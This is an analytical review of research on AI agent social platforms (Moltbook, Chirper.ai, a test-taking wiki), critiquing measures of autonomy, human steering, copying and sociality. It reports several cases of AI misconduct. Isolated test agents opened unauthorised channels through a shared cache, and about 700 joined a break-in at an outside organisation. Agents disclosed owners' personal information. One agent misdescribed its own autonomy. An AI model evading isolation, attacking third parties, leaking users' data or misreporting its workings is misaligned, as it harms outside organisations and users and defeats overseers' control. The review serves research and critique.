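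Inequality also grows as a site ages. In *No Human's Land*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare ten days of Moltbook with Reddit at several ages. They first removed 2,363 accounts that mostly repeated themselves and had written 84.7 percent of the comments.

| | Moltbook, 10 days | Reddit, 10 days | Reddit, 1 month | Reddit, 6 months | Reddit, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, attention received | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
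| Gini, attention given | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Users who never comment | 61.4% | 33.3% | 25.6% | 25.8% | 19.0% |
| Gini, attention given, commenters only | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The last row follows from the two above it. The team emphasises that attention given, meaning comments on other users' posts and replies to their comments, is more unequal on Moltbook than on Reddit at any age, but this is true only when silent users are included. Among users who comment, Moltbook falls between Reddit at six months and Reddit at five years. It reached that level in ten days, even with the most repetitive accounts excluded. The team captured only about 37 percent of all comments and missed mainly those in the largest threads, so the true figures could be higher.

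## How much of the text is the agents' own

Moltbook records which account sent a post but not who composed it. Ayan points out that the forum does not check whether an account is an agent acting alone, an agent following a person's orders, or a person. Researchers have looked for clues in the timing of posts and in the X accounts linked to agents, and one team has asked the operators. Estimates of the share of agents steered by people range from under a fifth to more than half.

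### Four degrees of autonomy

Suppose a post called "What I lose when a session ends" appears in m/consciousness. It could have come about in four ways:

- The agent woke on schedule, read the feed and wrote the post without any particular guidance from its operator.
- The agent woke on schedule, but its operator had described it in a configuration file as a melancholy philosopher preoccupied with memory.
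- The operator told the agent to write something sad about losing its memory.
- A person wrote the text and sent it through the API, or a script sent a stored copy.

The words could be identical in all four cases. The second case is hard to classify because the operator never sees the post in advance but has decided much of what it contains. 10a Labs compare such an agent to a programmable persona. The operator sets its beliefs, voice and topics, though some operators give their agents far more freedom than others.

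### Li's timing method

Li measures how far an agent departs from the even rhythm of its heartbeat, since human prompting disrupts that rhythm. Li works out the gaps between an agent's posts and computes their coefficient of variation,

v = s / m,

where m is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation. Four gaps of four hours each give 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give 1.3. Li calls an agent autonomous if v is below 0.5 and human-influenced if it is above 1. Comments do not count, because an agent can answer a mention without waiting for its next scheduled visit.

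Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts up to February 10, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and 29.9 percent fell in between. The other 46,094 agents, 82 percent of the total, had posted too little to classify.

Li then checked whether other signs of human involvement agreed with the timing, and in the first version of the paper, dated February 7, they did. Of the most irregular agents, 28.5 percent had owners with no followers on X, compared with 18.3 percent of the most regular ones. Using a language model, Li also found more promotional or staged content in the irregular agents' posts. In the revision five days later, which covered more data, neither owners nor content was significantly related to timing. Li had replaced the language model with simple text patterns, so the content results are not directly comparable between versions.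 Li concludes that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement, but timing might also measure something other than human involvement.

The 44-hour outage is therefore the main remaining check. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li infers that people brought their agents back first, while scheduled agents stayed offline until their operators noticed. But Li also reports that 47.9 percent of agents were autonomous from February 3 to 6, and attributes this to scheduled agents not needing manual reconnection. The two explanations conflict, since the reset disconnected every agent.

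Li also traced six famous subjects, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, to the first account that used certain keywords. None was clearly autonomous, but only four had posted enough to classify. If 15.3 percent of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). Also, the first account to use a word such as "existence" did not necessarily inspire the later posts.

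### Other causes of irregular timing

A scheduled agent can decide not to post. If it posts on a random share p of its visits, v is about √(1 − p). That gives 0.71 for an agent that posts on half of its visits, and v falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of them. Many of the agents in Li's middle group may therefore have had no human prompting.

The outage also makes agents' posting look irregular. An agent that posts ten times, exactly four hours apart except for one 48-hour gap, has a v of about 1.6. Li describes no correction for this. Any agent that posted several times before the outage and returned soon afterwards would probably count as human-influenced, which could explain much of the 87.7 percent. The shorter heartbeat interval introduced on February 5 would have added more variation.

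Automated agents can have irregular timing. In the crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end had irregular timing, with a coefficient above 0.7 for posts and comments together. These agents are plainly automated, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Regular timing also does not prove that an agent acts independently, since agents that Li classes as autonomous make up 64 percent of a cluster about minting the CLAW token, where fixed scripts are common.

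Lai and colleagues use a more lenient test, which a single long gap barely affects. An agent passes if at least half of its gaps are within a factor of about 2.7 of its typical gap (assuming the team used natural logarithms). They apply the test to agents with at least ten messages, an account at least 15 days old and no more than one silence of over a week.

| Source | Agents judged | Scheduled or autonomous | Steered by people |
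|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 7,807 | 26.5% | 36.8% |
| Li, revised version | 9,838 | 15.3% | 54.8% |
| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | 4,217 | The majority | 15–20% |
| Lai and colleagues | 38,199 | 78.7% | – |

The third estimate comes from posting patterns and statements in profiles, but the paper gives no details of the method. None of these studies had posts whose origin was known, so nobody has measured how often each method is wrong.

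### Four accounts with a shared rhythm

Timing is much better evidence when it links several accounts. The four accounts behind the comment flood, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected up to February 5 (32.4 percent), nearly all on the day of the flood. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments on those posts was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute.

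On average, the four accounts reached a new post about 12 minutes after it appeared. If they had acted independently, with random delays averaging 12 minutes, the typical gap between two of them would have been about eight minutes. A shared script is a much more likely explanation than independent action. The accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, so a language model probably wrote them, though a person must have planned the flood of comments.

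The 32.4 percent is a share of the comments Li collected. The whole forum had about 3.86 million comments by February 10, so the four accounts wrote at least 3.4 percent of them, possibly much more.

### Whether human influence fades in replies

Li also reports that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another, with a half-life of 0.58 reply steps (0.65 in the paper's first version). If the half-life were 0.58 steps, about 30 percent of the influence would remain after one reply and 9 percent after two.

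But Li fitted this curve to the number of words in each message. In threads started by human-influenced agents, posts averaged 119 words, direct comments 65 and replies to those comments 16. Comments are usually shorter than posts, whoever started the thread, so a drop in length doesn't show whether a person's ideas survived. In threads started by autonomous agents, the averages were 67, 68 and 38 words. Li gives a half-life of 0.72 steps for these threads, although length doesn't decline in the first step. The revised analysis also rests on only 267 threads. A better test would measure how long replies keep to the subject or claims of the original post.

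### How many people own the agents

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that its researchers gained access to the forum's unprotected database on January 31. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the forum consisted largely of people operating fleets of bots. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, of which only eight had more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

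The two studies counted different populations. Wiz divided all registered accounts by the number of owners, and that total could include any number of accounts that a script had registered and nobody had claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked only at agents linked to an X account.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile the two results. It reports that only 20,894 agents had posted by February 2, and that 17,745 of them had a linked X account. The second figure is close to the number of owners Wiz had found two days earlier. Most owners therefore probably had one agent that posted, while nearly all the other registered accounts were empty. Li's first version also fits this, with 18,651 owner accounts for 22,020 active agents. The ratio of 88 to 1 mainly reflects how easy it was to register accounts.

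A person can open several X accounts, so one X account per agent does not mean one person per agent. If Moltbook accepts only one agent per X account, the nearly one-to-one match between them would just reflect that rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 71.1 percent of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description, which is consistent with many being throwaways. Li found that 31 percent of agents shared a base name with at least two others, including 167 variants of "coalition_node". Some of these groups, such as the 125 variants of "Gpt", are probably coincidences, but together with the four flooding accounts they make the claim of "no bot farms" hard to accept.

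Wiz also changed an existing post, which showed that outsiders could rewrite them. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability early on February 1. The text of posts written before then may not have come from the named account.

### How agents resemble their owners

Luo and colleagues compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, emotion and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the agents had no public profile description. The team's explanation is that the same agent often handles its owner's files and messages, and picks up the owner's interests and style from them. The team also found that 34.6 percent of agents had revealed personal information about their owners, such as the owners' work, health or finances.

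If owners dictated posts, those posts would also resemble their tweets, although the team reports that the link between resemblance and disclosure remains when they allow for such accounts. The team collected each owner's most recent tweets on February 7, so some may have been written after the agent joined, or even about it. The team nonetheless states that the tweets predate the agents, which would rule out the agents having influenced the tweets.

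Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents rarely inherit their owners' identity, because the agents' profile descriptions share only 1.9 percent of their words with the owners'. But short profiles are weak evidence on this question, and comparing the agents' posts with their owners' tweets is more informative.

### What operators do

In July and August 2026, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 operators about how they kept their agents' posts novel, and later surveyed 53. Most of the interviewees described supplying material, setting limits and changing the setup when the results became dull, rather than writing individual posts.

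One operator talked with his agent at length about books and ideas, and said "I gave my agent a library card." Another noticed that his agent, which wrote about the cost of food, kept responding to the same things, so he widened its subject to finance. A third fed his agent theology, an invented religion and slug biology, and advised others to choose material that is not about AI. Operators with less varied agents had also noticed the repetition but cared less about it. One of them wanted his agent to behave as consistently as possible.

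In the survey, 50 of the 53 operators had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. In their most recent change, 39 percent of operators with more varied agents had adjusted the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6 percent of those with less varied agents. Operators of more varied agents did not intervene much more often than the others.

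The team also questioned the agents, and one answer shows that an agent's account of its own autonomy can be unreliable. The agent wrote that it could not post replies without its operator's approval, but the operator said there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

These operators are not typical. All 11 interviewees were men, most worked in technology, and the survey covered only agents whose posts differed more than average from those of other agents. People who dictated posts as a joke in January and then left are unlikely to appear in either group.

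### Which findings survive

Duplicate rates, topic shares and reply depths describe the text on the forum, so they are accurate no matter who wrote it. Jose and colleagues likewise ask readers to treat their findings on propaganda as patterns on Moltbook. Human steering becomes a problem when a study uses such figures to show how agents behave on their own.

Human steering is less likely to undermine findings about common subjects than findings about rare ones. Suppose people steered half of all posts, and those posts were three times as likely as the rest to be about consciousness. If 10 percent of all posts were about consciousness, 5 percent of the unsteered posts would still be about it. By contrast, a single operator could have produced all 646 of the anti-human posts in *Agents in the Wild* within minutes.

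The differences in style between agents and people probably also hold despite human involvement, because an operator who requests a post or sets a persona still leaves most of the wording to the model. If many people had typed the posts themselves, Moltbook's text should look more like Reddit's, and a classifier would have had more trouble telling the two apart.

Findings about how long agents stay and whether they return to a thread are weaker evidence about agents. An agent stops posting when its operator switches it off, and one that posts only on request may never see the replies. Li presents low reciprocity as a trait of autonomous agents but calculates it from every account in the network, whether classed as autonomous, human-influenced or neither.

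## Chirper.ai and other places where agents write to each other

Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents modelled on Twitter, opened in April 2023, before Moltbook. In June 2026, thousands of agents that were taking a timed test began leaving notes for one another on a small public wiki. Agents on these sites had different setups, memories and reasons to write, so comparing the sites helps identify which of Moltbook's patterns come from its design. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists newer sites, including MoltX and Clawk, which resemble X, and the messaging service Moltline.

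### How Chirper.ai works

A person creates a Chirper account by writing a short description of a character, and the platform's language model does nearly everything else. Hashemi and Macy (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* that the software repeatedly prompts the model to choose an action, such as posting, replying, following an account or searching the web. It also stores each agent's past posts and actions as memory. Moltbook agents, by contrast, run on various programs and, as Chen and colleagues point out, are also used elsewhere as assistants or coding agents.

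Chirper's agents have much more in common than Moltbook's, but they did not all run on one model. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023) report in *Are you in a Masquerade?* that the developers told them in May 2023 that the model was ChatGPT. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) report in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* that the platform used a pool of model variants over the following year and that its backend changed around July 2023. The agents also had some human direction. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) mention in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* that creators can tell their agents to comment on particular posts.

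| Chirper corpus | Dates | Agents | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and Zhao | Apr – Jun 2023 | 32,232 | 1.87 million posts |
| Fadaei and colleagues | May 2023 – Apr 2024 | about 70,000 | over 140 million posts |
| Hashemi and Macy | Apr 2023 – May 2024 | 32,000 | 7 million posts, English only |
| Zhu, He and colleagues | Up to the crawl, published Apr 2025 | 65,856 | 1.49 million posts, 6.30 million comments |

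Fadaei's and Zhu's teams cover similar numbers of agents, but Fadaei's dataset has 18 times as much text. Neither paper explains the difference. Fadaei's team had help from the platform, while Zhu's crawled its public pages. After Fadaei's team filtered for active, English-language agents, only about 1.5 million original posts remained.

### The 2023 studies

Li, Yang and Zhao measured how much each account repeats itself, using the average cosine similarity between its posts. The mean was 0.453 on Chirper, compared with 0.321 for human Twitter users and 0.305 for older kinds of Twitter bots. The character descriptions probably explain much of the repetition on Chirper, because they are most of the information the model has when it plays a character. The team extracted five keywords from each post, and in 58 percent of Chirper posts at least one also appeared among the keywords of the account's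 description, compared with 10 percent for humans and 33 percent for the older bots. Chirper descriptions may be longer than Twitter profiles, however, which would produce more matches.

Current events had little effect on the agents' posts. #Russia came up about 110 times a day on Chirper throughout the second half of June 2023. On Twitter, it rose from about 500,000 posts a day to nearly 3.5 million around June 24, during the Wagner mutiny. Chirper instructed its agents to search for trends, but this evidently did not keep them up to date.

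Fewer than 3 percent of the texts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, as measured mostly by the Perspective service. Sexual harassment made up 38.5 percent of the toxic behaviour, threats 21.4 percent, trolling 13.7 percent and hatred of particular groups 6.3 percent. A few accounts wrote almost all of the trolling. A language model refused to write racist posts when the team asked it directly, and the team could not explain why some Chirper accounts had written them.

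Li, Yang and Zhao also state that over 99 percent of accounts had never posted toxic content. Hashemi and Macy used the same 0.5 threshold and found that 31 percent of agents had posted something toxic at least once. Their data cover a year, while Li, Yang and Zhao's cover three months, which explains some of the gap. The 99 percent may also refer to each account's average toxicity score, which Li, Yang and Zhao calculated as well.

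In *Analyzing Character and Consciousness in AI-Generated Social Content*, Luo (2023) mostly questioned accounts created for the study instead of analysing existing posts. Ten accounts took each test ten times. They picked out their own text from a pair in 98 percent of trials and their own conversation in 72 percent, but met all the criteria for improving an earlier reply in only 5 percent. On two tests of whether they could track another person's false belief, they passed 88 and 100 percent of trials. In the published example of the text-recognition test, the agent had written the text one message earlier, so it only had to match words that were probably still in its context. Luo leaves open whether the agents are conscious.

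Luo also tested how readily agents accept an answer from another agent. Luo asked them ten questions with invented answers, such as the name of a planet in the Andromeda galaxy, and then added an agent that supplied the answers. The agents adopted an average of 9.9 of the ten answers without any rules about rewards, and 4.3 and 4.8 under two schemes of rewards and penalties.

### Chirper.ai and a human platform

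Zhu, He and colleagues compared Chirper with 16.1 million posts from 2024 on the largest server of Mastodon, a human social network. The paper gives the number of Mastodon users as 117,000 in one place and 177,355 in another.

Agents used emojis in 23 percent of their posts and comments, compared with 3 percent on Mastodon. They also wrote more about themselves. The team looked for personal details such as location, health or work in posts with first-person pronouns. On average, 42 percent of an agent's posts contained such details, compared with 23 percent of a person's. The agents often took these details from their descriptions, so the details mostly describe invented lives.

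Agents mentioned other accounts in 31 percent of their texts, compared with 3 percent on Mastodon. Of the 232,858 mentions of accounts missing from the team's dataset, the paper classifies 99.83 percent as invented. Its summary applies that figure to all mentions, but about 2.4 million texts contain a mention, so the invented share is probably much smaller. Some of the missing accounts may also have been deleted rather than invented.

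Abusive text was uncommon on Chirper. The team classed 1.5 percent of its posts and comments as harassment, compared with 0.4 percent for Mastodon's bots. They classed 1.3 percent as toxic, 0.8 percent as profane, 0.8 percent as violent, and 0.6 percent as insulting.

The descriptions had a large effect on abuse. The classifiers marked the descriptions of about 15 percent of agents as abusive, and these agents wrote 56 percent of the harassing texts, about seven times as many per agent as the others. The team instead emphasises that 31 percent of the agents with harmless descriptions also posted something abusive. Classifier errors could account for part of that figure. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of texts would flag at least one text from 30 percent of agents with 118 texts each, the corpus average.

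Only 16.6 percent of abusive comments appeared under abusive posts, and the team concludes that most abusive comments need no provocation. But that share is low because abusive posts are rare. On average, 16.7 percent of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0 percent on other posts. Moltbook shows a similar pattern.

On Chirper, 76 percent of accounts belong to one group in which every account can reach every other through follow links, compared with 26 percent on Mastodon. Two accounts linked to the same account are less likely to be linked to each other on Chirper than on Mastodon (clustering coefficients of 0.095 and 0.149). Hashemi and Macy find that 42.8 percent of follow links on Chirper are returned, which is similar to human platforms. This figure is not comparable with Moltbook's reciprocity figures, which are for replies.

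Zhu's team also trained a classifier to find abusive agents from their network positions alone. In a test set where half the agents were abusive, the classifier caught 83 percent of the abusive agents, and 63 percent of the agents it flagged were abusive. The team suggests that platform managers could use it. But only 1,541 of the 45,415 active agents were abusive by the same definition, so at the same error rates, only about one in 18 flagged agents would be abusive.

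General-purpose AI text detectors did poorly on Chirper. Given one text by an agent and one by a person, the best detector scored the agent's as more machine-like 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Goyal and colleagues' classifier did far better on Moltbook and Reddit, but they had trained it on text from both sites, so the difference does not show that Chirper's text is more human than Moltbook's.

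### Whether Chirper's agents influence one another

Hashemi and Macy find that agents' posts gradually moved away from their initial descriptions. They also find that the similarity between agents linked by a follow grew about sixfold over a year, even among the 4,805 agents that had no initial description. They see this as consistent with social influence, but a change of model could also have made all agents more alike. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison with unlinked agents over the same months.

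Fadaei and colleagues account for changes that affect everyone. They had a language model score each agent's weekly posts from 0 (stereotypically masculine wording) to 100 (stereotypically feminine), and then fitted

change in score = φ × own previous score + γ × average previous score of followed agents,

with further terms for each agent and each week. A positive γ means that agents move towards those they follow. It was near zero early in the year, clearly positive in weeks 33 to 48, and uncertain at the end. Agents also chose whom to follow partly by similarity in the first eight weeks, when a difference of one standard deviation in score lowered the odds of a new link by 17.5 percent. In weeks 17 to 32, they slightly favoured agents with different scores. The evidence for influence is therefore better than Hashemi and Macy's, but it concerns a single feature of style and covers only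 part of the year.

### The wiki of June 2026

Agents on the wiki had a practical reason to read one another's text. They were taking tests run by OpenAI, in which each agent answered a series of timed questions about public statistics. Many found that they could edit the wiki and used it to record questions and answers for others taking the same test, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the complete record of edits.

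The record contains 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames, most of them from June 16 to 22. The team limited its main analysis to the 5,929 edits made under the 1,201 usernames that had been used to write on a page about a test question. An agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, but its pages stayed up for a median of about 15 days. Later agents could learn from earlier ones only by reading what they had left.

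The wiki had no index. An agent could see the page it was on and a feed of the latest edits. The record preserves both, so researchers can compare what each agent wrote with the text it could see at the time, which is difficult on Moltbook.

### Three copying models

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia propose that agents copied whatever was in view, in proportion to how common it was. They built a simple model for each of three choices: which page to write on, what username to take and how to word a message.

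In the page model, an agent starts a new page with probability 0.26. Otherwise it picks one of the last 100 lines of the feed at random and writes on that line's page, so a page with 20 of those lines has a 20 percent chance of being picked. Each edit puts the page back at the top of the feed, so a few pages attract many agents even though no agent prefers popular pages. In the model, 2.8 percent of pages attract at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1 percent on the wiki.

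Usernames consisted of pieces such as Open, Research, Helper and Scout. In the name model, each agent combines three pieces, copying each from the last 30 names with probability 0.93 and inventing it with probability 0.07. The model produces 252 different pieces, and the wiki had 256. The match is weak evidence for the model, because the team chose the invention rate partly to achieve it, and 1,201 agents × 3 pieces × 0.07 is 252. The model also reproduces how common the other pieces were, which is better evidence.

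The wording model covers 17 pairs of alternatives, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. An agent chooses the first form with probability

P = a + (1 − a − b)ρ,

where ρ is that form's share of the uses already on the page, a is the chance of writing the first form whatever the page contains, and b is the chance of writing the second. If no earlier use is on the page, the model looks at the last 30 uses elsewhere. For terms coined on the wiki, a and b add up to 0.09 on average, so agents nearly always followed the page. For habits such as capitalisation, they add up to 0.28. The result is a patchwork, in which each page is fairly consistent but differs from others. Two uses on the same page agree more often than two on different pages, by 0.19 on the wiki and 0.15 in the model.

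The paper describes each model as having one free parameter, but the wording model has two for each pair. Shared tasks could also produce some of the apparent copying. Agents with the same test arrived at about the same time and needed the same page, so that page would fill the feed and newcomers would choose it even if they were going by its subject rather than copying. Shared tasks may also help explain why "OECD" became common in usernames on June 20, since the OECD was a source of test questions. The models show that copying could produce these patterns, but not that it was the only cause.

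The wording results are harder to explain by shared tasks, since an agent answering a question about statistics has little reason to prefer "R4" to "#4". When one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent uses elsewhere, agents used the page's more common form 72 percent of the time.

### What recurs and what depends on design

| | Moltbook | Chirper.ai | June 2026 wiki |
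|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agents | Many operators, with different models | The platform, with a changing pool of models | One company, during tests |
| Memory | Varies with the agent's setup | Stored record of past posts and actions | None after the test |
| Reason to write | Checklist or operator's request | Prompt to choose a social action | Help with a timed test |

Agents on both Chirper and Moltbook wrote about conflict between AI and humans. Humans were the seventh most common topic in Hashemi and Macy's Chirper data, with hashtags such as #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. Moltbook's instructions therefore cannot be the only source of such posts. AI was among the five most common subjects of Chirper's character descriptions, so the people who created the accounts probably encouraged these posts.

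Most other subjects seem to depend on the setup. Cats, Yellowstone Park and conspiracy theories were among the most popular topics on Chirper, where many agents played people with hobbies. Chakraborty and colleagues find that on Moltbook, even discussions in broad areas such as entertainment often turned to AI identity, memory or coordination between agents. Moltbook agents' instructions refer to their lives as agents, whereas a Chirper agent's description can give it a home town and a job.

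Differences in memory may explain how quickly agents adapt, but agents don't seem to need memory to adapt. Chirper's agents, which kept a record of their posts, seem to have changed over months. The wiki's agents had no memory of earlier visits but adopted local wording in their first messages. Moltbook agents may do the same, which could explain why their first posts already resemble those of the communities they join.

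The effect of using one model or many is harder to isolate. Chirper and Moltbook also differ in layout, instructions and memory, and language models improved for nearly three years between their launches. Simulations that keep the forum fixed and change only the models, like Roytburg and Ippolito's, are a better test.

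## What the statistics can show about AI sociality and alignment

People have concluded from Moltbook's text that its agents are not social, that they show real collective behaviour, that some of their posts reveal dangerous tendencies, and that the rarity of such posts is reassuring. Each of these conclusions depends on at least one inference that post and reply counts cannot support.

### Whether the agents are social

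Holtz takes "social" to mean sustained exchange in which participants respond to one another. A forum can look social without this, if many agents react separately to the same popular post or if most posts go unanswered. Zerhoudi and colleagues find that Moltbook meets a standard definition of a social network site, because it has profiles, lists of connections and ways to browse them. But they argue that it lacks what these features support among people, such as relationships, trust and useful information. Holtz is more cautious and leaves open whether the agents imitate human sociality or have a different kind.

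There is good evidence that reciprocal and lasting exchanges are rare on AI agent forums. Incomplete crawls make them look rarer than they are, but they are still rarer than on Reddit when researchers apply the same definitions to both.

The definition is easier to dispute, because agents can affect one another without conversing. On the June 2026 wiki, agents adopted wording from others they had never spoken to. Sceptics can reply that any such influence should appear in an agent's later writing, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tests for this.

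### Tests of adaptation and influence

The paper defines AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. Its data end on February 8 and exclude posts repeated more than 1,000 times.

One test asks whether agents write more of what gets upvotes. For each block of ten posts by an agent, the team averaged the embeddings of the three posts with the highest scores (top) and the three with the lowest (bottom). They then measured how the next ten posts had moved:

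NP = [d(next, bottom) − d(current, bottom)] − [d(next, top) − d(current, top)],

where d is cosine distance. If an agent moves 0.02 further from its unpopular posts and 0.03 closer to its popular ones, NP is 0.05. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the team shuffled the scores within each block.

The team also tested whether an agent's writing moves closer to a post after the agent comments on it. They compared that post with the 20 posts the agent wrote before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's writing moved no closer, and the results were much the same for random posts from the same day. Agents with at least ten posts also showed no general movement towards the forum's average content between the first and second halves of their histories.

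These tests mostly cover very busy agents. To fill the windows, an agent must post 20 times for the first test and 40 for the second, in less than two weeks. The median agent in Ayan's data posted three times in two months. Busy accounts are the most likely to run on fixed scripts, which cannot adapt to anything. Ten accounts also wrote over 40 percent of the comments in the data, and two of them, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, are among the four that flooded the forum. If these accounts posted enough to qualify, they could dominate the comment test.

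An average over 20 later posts would also hide an influence that lasts for only one or two. Agents can't respond to vote scores they never look up, and the checklist did not direct them to activity on their own posts until March. The tests are good evidence that busy agents did not lastingly change their subjects in response to others, but they provide much less evidence about brief influence on ordinary agents.

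The team also looked for leaders by ranking agents each day with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents reply to it. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. But the data cover less than two weeks, which is little time for lasting leaders to emerge.

The team published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, five got comments that named a user or post, and only one got valid recommendations. The team concludes that the forum has no shared memory. That may be right, but the 30 unanswered posts don't show which users or posts the agents would have named.

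### Whether the setup is to blame

Even if the agents are not social on Moltbook, they might be elsewhere. Zerhoudi and colleagues try to separate the effects of the instructions from those of the models. They call a behaviour instruction-driven if it changed when Moltbook edited its instruction files, and model-driven if it persisted through all six edits. They classify agents' absence from the threads they started as model-driven.

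This inference is weak, because a behaviour can also persist when the relevant instruction stays the same. The team itself attributes the absence of authors to a missing checklist step, which Moltbook added only days before the data end.

Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, suggests that Moltbook's agents lacked a shared task that mattered. He compares them with two groups of agents that OpenAI had deployed on other tasks. One group used the June wiki. The other was about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another but found that they could leave messages in a shared software cache by creating directories with chosen names. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one came to direct hundreds of others. About 700 took part in a several-day break-in at an outside organisation.

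Both groups had a hard task and a reason to cooperate, but they differed from Moltbook's agents in other ways. One company ran them all, and OpenAI suspects that training its models to work with other agents encouraged them to open unauthorised channels. A shared task alone is also not enough. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a set of tests in which each agent has only part of the information needed. The agents communicated actively, but groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks. Simon presents the role of a shared task as a hypothesis, and testing it would require varying the task while keeping the agents the same.

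Moltbook could run such an experiment, since agents download their checklist from its server. It could send a random half of them a version with a joint task, or one that tells authors to return to their threads. Suppose 13 percent of agents normally return to one of their own threads within a week. With 3,000 agents in each group, a rise to 16 percent would be more than three times the standard error, so even the smaller forum of October might have enough agents. But the two groups would share threads, so a change in one could affect the other. Logs of what each agent read would help separate the direct effect from this spillover.

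### Human-like regularities

De Marzo and colleagues argue that Moltbook shows real collective behaviour. A few posts attract very many comments, and attention to a post fades in a regular way, as on human platforms. Nobody programmed these patterns into the agents, so the team attributes them to interactions among agents, which follow majorities and favour already popular content.

The patterns are well documented, although the team acknowledges that some held only in the launch weeks. Holtz objects that such patterns can also arise without social exchange. In his reply network, two connected agents are 2.91 steps apart on average, slightly closer than Facebook users were in the early 2010s. But a single account that comments on everyone's posts would put every pair of authors within two steps of each other, even if nobody answered it.

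In another example, De Marzo and colleagues divide the depth and width of each thread by √n, where n is the number of comments, and find that depth falls as width rises, with an exponent of −0.97. Researchers had found the same inverse relationship on Reddit and Twitter. On Moltbook it arises because threads get wider but hardly any deeper as they grow. If depth were constant and width proportional to n, the exponent would be exactly −1. The relationship can also come from a branching process in which depth and width both grow as √n, which would produce much deeper conversations, so the curve alone is not enough to determine how threads grow.

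The half-hourly growth rate γ, which measures fading attention, has a similar problem. If comments arrived at a constant rate, so that N(t) = ct, the result would be

γ(t) = ct / c(t − Δt) − 1 = Δt / (t − Δt),

which falls roughly as 1/t although attention has not faded at all. The measured exponent of −1.23 is steeper and does imply that comments slow down. But a feed that puts new posts first could cause this without the agents influencing one another.

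One could reply that collective behaviour does not require conversation. In De Marzo and colleagues' study of the June wiki, copying alone was enough to concentrate many agents on a few pages. Copying is a collective process because each agent's choice changes what the next one sees. On this view, Moltbook can have collective dynamics without being social in Holtz's sense, so the first two conclusions are compatible. Researchers could test whether copying or the feed's ranking produces the patterns on Moltbook by showing randomly chosen agents a shuffled feed without vote or comment counts and checking whether their comments still concentrate on a few posts.

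It is also unclear whose behaviour the patterns describe. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a society of agents needs four properties: members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population with sustained interaction. The paper gives automated trading as a counterexample. Trading programs interact in large numbers under strict rules, but they follow fixed strategies, so the members of any society there are the firms that run them.

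Lee and colleagues consider Moltbook strong on scale and complexity, but add that public posts cannot show how far agents make their own decisions or have stable objectives. Their assessment of scale and complexity may be too generous, since their definition requires sustained interaction and most Moltbook agents soon stopped writing.

### Rewards, norms and conflict

*MoltNet* uses data up to February 28 to make a more specific case for human-like behaviour. It reports that agents respond to upvotes, enforce norms and spread conflict. The claim about upvotes seems to contradict the test of votes described above, but the evidence for it is weak.

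The team calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share is about 60 percent for the agents with the most karma and falls to about 35 percent for those in the middle of the ranking. They interpret this as a response to reward. But if the most upvoted of an agent's n posts came at a random point, the expected share after it would be

(n − 1) / (2n),

which is 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 49 percent for one with 50. Agents with little karma probably posted less, which would lower their share. The 60 percent is above what chance predicts, but posts from the first days generally received more upvotes, so a busy agent's top post would tend to come early in its history anyway.

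*MoltNet* also finds that 71 percent of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their profile after their most upvoted post than before it. However, the paper also shows this similarity falling over agents' first seven days, in an analysis that does not consider votes. Many agents begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction tends to resemble a profile. Splitting each agent's history at a random post instead would show how much of the decline is unrelated to upvotes.

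The evidence on norms is better. The team found 886 different posts that discussed token minting in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that the minting posts had not reached, so those agents were evidently responding to activity elsewhere on the forum. The paper does not test whether the complaints made anyone stop minting, so they show disapproval but not successful enforcement.

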